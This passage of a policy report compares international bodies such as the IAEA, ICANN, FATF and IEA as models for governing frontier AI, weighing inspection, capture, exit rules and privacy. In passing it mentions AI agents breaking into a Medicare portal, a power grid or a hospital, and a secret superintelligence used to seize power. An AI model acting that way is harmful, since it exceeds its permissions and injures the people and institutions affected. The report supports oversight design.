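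Rules on conflicts of interest are harder to design because few people understand frontier models. A five-year ban on hiring from AI companies would leave the agency short of experts. The agency could instead bar new staff from working on matters involving their former employer for two years, and pay departing staff for a year if they are temporarily barred from joining a company they inspected. Paying departing staff would be expensive because AI companies pay so well. The attempted sale of .org, in which former ICANN executives were on the buyer's side, suggests that the rule for departing staff would also have to cover advisers and senior managers.

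Published reasons make it easier to spot a decision that the evidence doesn't support, but only if outsiders can check the evidence. The World Bank published the scores and methods behind its yearly ranking of countries' business regulations. In 2021 an outside law firm concluded that, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members, staff had changed data under pressure from senior managers, raising China from 85th to 78th place in the 2018 edition. One of the managers denied wrongdoing. An AI agency would have to keep some test details secret, so it would also need a court or an independent panel that could see those details.

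Affected groups would have more influence with votes than with invitations to comment. The International Labour Organization has given employers and workers votes since 1919. Each country sends four delegates to its main conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. An AI body could give seats to groups such as patients, journalists and workers. Governments or companies might try to fill those seats with allies, so the groups would need to choose their own representatives and publish who funds them. If the AI for Good commission added five independent members, they and the two existing non-profit members would still hold only seven of 49 seats.

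### Does company support prove a proposal is self-serving?

Critics have reasons to distrust OpenAI's motives. In 2025 it asked the Trump administration for protection from burdensome state laws (Fortune, 2025). Some critics called its 2026 policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026). A single set of international standards would also save OpenAI money, and a forum that distributed American models would give it customers.

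But a proposal that serves its author can also serve everyone else. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals, endorsed international limits on them. It preferred global limits to rules that bound only American companies, and it could hope to sell the substitutes. The treaty that followed the next year has been a great success. Brookings, which receives donations from Google and Meta, calls the AI companies' proposal obviously self-serving but recommends accepting it if civil society takes part and governments can enforce the result.

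OpenAI's motives for supporting a proposal matter less than whether the final rules would constrain it when they became inconvenient. A regulator that cannot block a release would place little burden on OpenAI, while a duty to tell victims promptly about break-ins would have placed some burden on it in the summer of 2026. Lehane admitted in September that OpenAI was now supporting some bills it had not endorsed before.

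### Can anyone understand frontier AI without the companies?

Altman told the G7 leaders that technologists "have special knowledge about AI" but no special wisdom about humanity, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026). The claim about knowledge is true in an important sense, because outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, and the company's engineers may be the only people who know how they trained it.

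That is a good reason to question those engineers, but not to give their employer a vote. OpenAI says that tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute led to improvements in its systems, so government experts can evidently find problems the company has missed. The two institutes had access because OpenAI agreed to it. An international body could make that access compulsory, hire some former company staff and have evaluators from different countries repeat the most important tests.

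Other tasks need much less technical knowledge. An official would not need to know how the agent got into the Medicare portal to check whether OpenAI had warned Australia within a fixed number of days.

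## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases include working organisations, treaties, proposals and a hotline. Where a case covered two bodies, the table shows the more powerful one.

| Body | Strongest power | Source of authority | Verification | Response to a breach | Exit rule | Likeliest captor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspect nuclear sites | Treaties | Accounts, seals, cameras, visits | Report to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Three months' notice under the NPT | Powerful member states |
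| ICANN | Remove a company from the domain business | Contracts | Complaints and public records | Loss of the contract | A company can give up its contract and its business | The domain industry |
| UN cybercrime convention | Oblige states to preserve data for each other | Treaty, not yet in force | Members' reviews | Arbitration, unless the state has opted out | One year's notice | Governments that want to pursue critics |
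| Harnessing AI Risk | Own the most advanced AI | Treaty written by a constituent assembly | Monitoring of researchers and data centres | Embargoes, joint military strikes | Very hard to leave | A majority of members, or intelligence agencies |
| MIRI draft | Ban or license training | Treaty led by the US and China | Chip tracking, inspectors, spies | Sanctions, sabotage, bombing | One year's notice, with chips disabled | The US and Chinese governments |
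| Finnish-Norwegian institution | Set standards and enable verification | General Assembly vote or treaty | Independent evaluators | Not specified | Not specified | Governments protecting their own companies |
| US-China incident channel | Receive incident reports | Agreement between two leaders | None agreed | None | Either side can stop answering | Either government |
| OpenAI's forum | Certify users and withhold models | US-led group of governments | Tests and certification | Loss of access to models | Not specified | The US government and AI companies |

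Only the IAEA and ICANN have years of practice. The harshest responses to a breach appear in proposals that no government has adopted, and none of the eight bodies could realistically punish the United States or China. ICANN comes closest to enforcing its own rules, because a company that breaks them loses something ICANN controls. The IAEA has to refer its hardest cases to the Security Council.

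Eight cases are too few to show what makes an institution work, especially when several exist only on paper. Studies of many treaties and organisations provide a useful check.

### Do treaties work?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved. They could combine the results of 82, which covered 53 treaties.

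Each result was converted to a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), so that results as different as trade and child labour could be compared. If one treaty cuts pollution by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5, its z-score is 4. If another cuts child labour by 10 per cent with a standard error of 10, its z-score is only 1, although its effect may be five times as large. The method is therefore better at showing whether treaties have a detectable effect than how much good they do.

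Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour, but every UN member except the United States has joined it, so researchers have almost no non-members for comparison. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

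Hoffman and his colleagues also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement. Only treaties with enforcement did better. This fits the game described earlier, in which inspection raises p but deters nobody if c is zero.

But the evidence for this finding is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, enforcement mechanisms existed in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The result outside trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties, which may have done better for other reasons. Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

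The trade result applies best to AI proposals that offer members something they want, such as market access or the use of advanced models. The human rights result is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which has no penalties.

The result for security treaties is much weaker evidence about a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban would try to prevent something that has never happened. If a treaty cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years would rise from 61 to 78 per cent. That would be a large benefit, but we could not tell from 50 years without nuclear war whether the treaty had worked, because that outcome was already likely without it.

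### How many organisations stay active?

An organisation can keep meeting for decades without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) rated 70 international economic organisations year by year between 1948 and 2013. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded with each other at least as much as their wealth, distance and shared history would predict. It counted as a zombie if it stayed active but its members traded less than predicted. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

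*Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist. This doesn't contradict Gray's lower figure, because the count covers organisations of every kind over two centuries.

Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could make decisions independently and their headquarters were in an attractive city. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives its own staff for working there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 per cent in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Both findings are correlations. But independence also lets staff serve their own interests, as the managers of the UN Office for Project Services did.

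The percentages do not apply to AI, because no formula predicts how much AI risk a group of countries should face. The finding on staff probably does apply, because an AI agency would have to compete for workers with companies that pay several times as much, wherever it put its headquarters.

In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. This could show whether the UN's Global Dialogue was becoming less active, but not whether its meetings changed anything.

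### When do members leave?

Countries withdrew from international organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or three to four times a year, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). About 90 per cent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal, and about half of the countries that left later rejoined.

Governments often threaten to leave international organisations as a way of bargaining. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and withdrew the threat before the notice period ended. His 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies included only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs.

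Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no tendency for governments to leave organisations with tougher enforcement more quickly than others. This is encouraging for supporters of a strong AI body because it suggests that governments can tolerate some loss of sovereignty. But governments choose which organisations to join, and they tend to accept strong powers only where they expect to agree with the other members, which the United States and China would not expect of each other.

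A country was more likely to leave if its policies had moved away from those of other members or if its power was declining. When a founder left, the organisation became more likely to collapse. A powerful member's exit could also lead others to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years.

The high rate at which countries rejoin organisations they have left would not help much with a ban on superintelligence. A country can leave a health organisation for four years, then rejoin and resume its work, but a country that leaves an AI ban for that long might build superintelligence in the meantime.

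### Which powers prevent which harms?

| Power | Against catastrophic harm | Against liberty-related harm | Danger to liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Helps governments judge the risk | Documents surveillance and censorship | Small |
| Set standards | Makes safety tests comparable | Can require encryption or a right of appeal | Can make filtering seem normal |
| Receive incident reports | Gives other countries time to react | Can alert spyware victims | Reports may contain private data |
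| Certify | Helps buyers avoid unsafe models | Can identify secure phones | The certifier may demand secret access |
| Inspect | Can detect banned training | Can expose a secret attempt to seize power | Inspectors may see private data |
| License | Can stop a dangerous model before release | Can attach conditions on surveillance | Officials decide who may use AI |
| Sanction | Deters cheating | Can punish companies that sell spyware to repressive states | May cut off innocent users |
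| Own the technology | Could end the race between laboratories | Could share access more widely | Puts the most powerful AI in one place |

The first three powers help against both kinds of harm with few drawbacks, although they cannot stop a determined government. Inspection makes the conflict serious, and how serious depends on what the inspectors look at.

Suppose a government scans the messages of 1 billion people to find 100 who are planning to make a pathogen. The system finds 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent people. The police receive about 100,000 names, and 99.9 per cent of them belong to innocent people.

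Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 large data centres, of which ten are hiding banned training. They catch nine and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the others, or about ten. This false-positive rate is 100 times as high, but nearly half of the centres they suspect are hiding banned training. Companies wrongly suspected can clear themselves by opening their records, and the monitoring doesn't require reading a billion people's messages.

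Inspectors can monitor large training runs without intruding much on privacy if they only count chips, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun declared training. Monitoring inference threatens privacy much more because inspectors might see what people ask an AI model and how it answers, including a doctor's questions about a patient. But limits on training would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, and the more danger comes from models already in use, the harder it will be to prevent catastrophes without watching ordinary people.

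Inspection can also protect liberty. A president or a company could use a secret superintelligence to take power, and people outside the project might learn about it only from inspectors. Those inspectors would need the right to enter government laboratories, but national security exemptions usually keep them out.

For most other liberty-related harms, courts have a better record than global bodies. An American judge ordered NSO Group to stop targeting WhatsApp users, and European judges annulled the freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets. A global body can contribute by limiting its own powers, as ICANN did by adopting bylaws that bar it from regulating content. But such a limit protects people only from that body, and their own government can still censor them.

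### Trade-offs between the powers

Strong powers are hard to combine with wide membership. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue are open to the whole world but cannot order anyone to do anything. The MIRI draft would start with two governments and let them ban research. If each country independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a strict rule, the chance that all of them accept it is 90 per cent for two countries, 36 per cent for 20 and close to zero for all 193 UN members. Real governments bargain and influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

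Poirier and Hoffman found suggestive evidence that treaties have less effect when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each country weakens the text. But the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which grew to more than 100 members, was among the best performers in their review. The IAEA and the OPCW also carry out inspections despite having nearly worldwide membership. Most of their members had no nuclear or chemical weapons to give up, though, whereas many governments want more AI.

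AI changes faster than governments can ratify amendments, so an AI body needs some power to act without asking every member. Small countries then risk having to follow rules they voted against. A right to leave is one protection against this. Among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, those that decided by majority or weighted vote were more likely to have an exit clause than those that required unanimity. Guerreschi's plan combines majority voting with a very difficult exit, which would remove that protection.

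The MIRI draft handles emergencies better because the director-general's changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. An AI body with more members could use the same rule and require a broad majority to extend an emergency measure. Governments can also act faster by signing a political declaration instead of a treaty. Hoffman and his colleagues found larger effects soon after countries signed a treaty than after it took legal force. This gives some support to declarations such as the Paris Call, although it may also mean that early enthusiasm fades.

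**Secrecy and accountability.** Inspectors cannot publish a laboratory's security flaws or a method for making a pathogen. But if they publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether they treat allies and rivals alike. An agency could still disclose its funding, its members' votes, the number of inspections in each country and how long each case took. Judges with access to the secret evidence could review the rest. Under the cybercrime convention, by contrast, a person may never learn that two governments have exchanged her emails, so she cannot ask a court to review the request.

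### Two organisations that started small

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 to fight money laundering. It had 16 members and no treaty, and it published its first 40 recommendations within nine months. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. Member governments told their banks to look more closely at business with these places, which made payments slower and more expensive. The FATF added eight more in 2001. Russia became a member in 2003, and by 2006 the FATF had removed all 23 from the list because they had improved their rules.

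The pressure worked because outsiders needed foreign banks. It has worked much less well on Iran and North Korea, which are still on the FATF's blacklist. Governments could put similar pressure on a country that sheltered dangerous AI projects by telling chip sellers and cloud companies to check customers from that country more closely. That might work on a small country, but it would probably work less well on China, which makes its own chips and models.

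The FATF also shows how rules against crime can endanger liberty. In 2020 Turkey cited FATF standards when it passed a law giving the interior ministry more power over charities and human rights groups. The FATF had not asked for a crackdown on human rights groups, but the government could use its standards to make one look legitimate.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) grew out of the oil crisis that began in October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies. The United States invited other oil-importing countries to talks in February 1974, and 16 countries signed the founding agreement that November. They applied it provisionally from the day they signed, without waiting for every parliament to ratify it. Members must hold emergency oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and a 7 per cent loss of supply can trigger a system for sharing oil.

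The IEA put little pressure on outsiders. Countries that wanted its help had to join and accept the stock rule, but France stayed out until 1992, and oil exporters never had to agree to anything. Outsiders still benefit when members release oil and the world price falls.

An AI body could copy the IEA's use of a trigger that members agree on before a crisis, although an oil shortage is much easier to measure than a dangerous capability. The IEA's founding would be harder to copy. Oil importers could protect themselves without the exporters' consent, but a small group of countries could not halt frontier AI without the United States and China. Such a group could still share incident reports, test models together and set conditions for access to its markets.

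### One organisation or several?

The best argument for one organisation is that a serious AI incident would involve several areas of policy. If an AI agent entered a power grid, network operators might see its traffic, police might have a suspect, and AI evaluators might recognise the model. Four bodies could each have part of the answer and waste hours deciding who should act, whereas one organisation could put the evidence together. Barbados could also send experts to one headquarters more easily than to four.

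A single organisation could also tie benefits to inspections. A government might accept inspections in return for cheap access to AI, for example, and lose that access if it cheated. If separate bodies controlled the inspections and the benefits, the body controlling the benefits might decline to act on the inspectors' findings, as the Security Council can decline to act on the IAEA's.

The best argument for having several bodies is that it limits the damage if one fails. Suppose each organisation has a 10 per cent chance of being captured. With three independent bodies, the chance that all are captured is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is captured is 27 per cent. Three bodies are therefore safer than one if any of them can raise the alarm alone, but less safe if all three must cooperate before anyone can respond. The advantage also shrinks if the same governments and companies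 fund all three.

Separate bodies can have different members, too. China and the United States might join an organisation that only tries to prevent AI catastrophes, while countries with strong privacy laws agree on tighter limits on surveillance. If a government left one body, it would still belong to the others. Gray expected competition between similar organisations to weaken them but found no clear link, so some overlap may be less harmful than it seems. But Gray compared economic organisations, which did not have to respond to an emergency within hours.

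The two arguments suggest dividing the work by the information each body needs. Setting safety standards, inspecting frontier laboratories and receiving AI incident reports require the same experts and much of the same evidence, so one body should do all three. It should have no access to private messages. Other bodies should handle police cooperation and the security of communications, and a court independent of all these bodies should hear complaints.

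The bodies would need a common format for incident reports, officers on duty at all hours and strict rules on sharing data. If an agent attacked a hospital, for example, the AI inspectorate could give the police the agent's internet address and a record of what it did there, but not other people's conversations with the same model.
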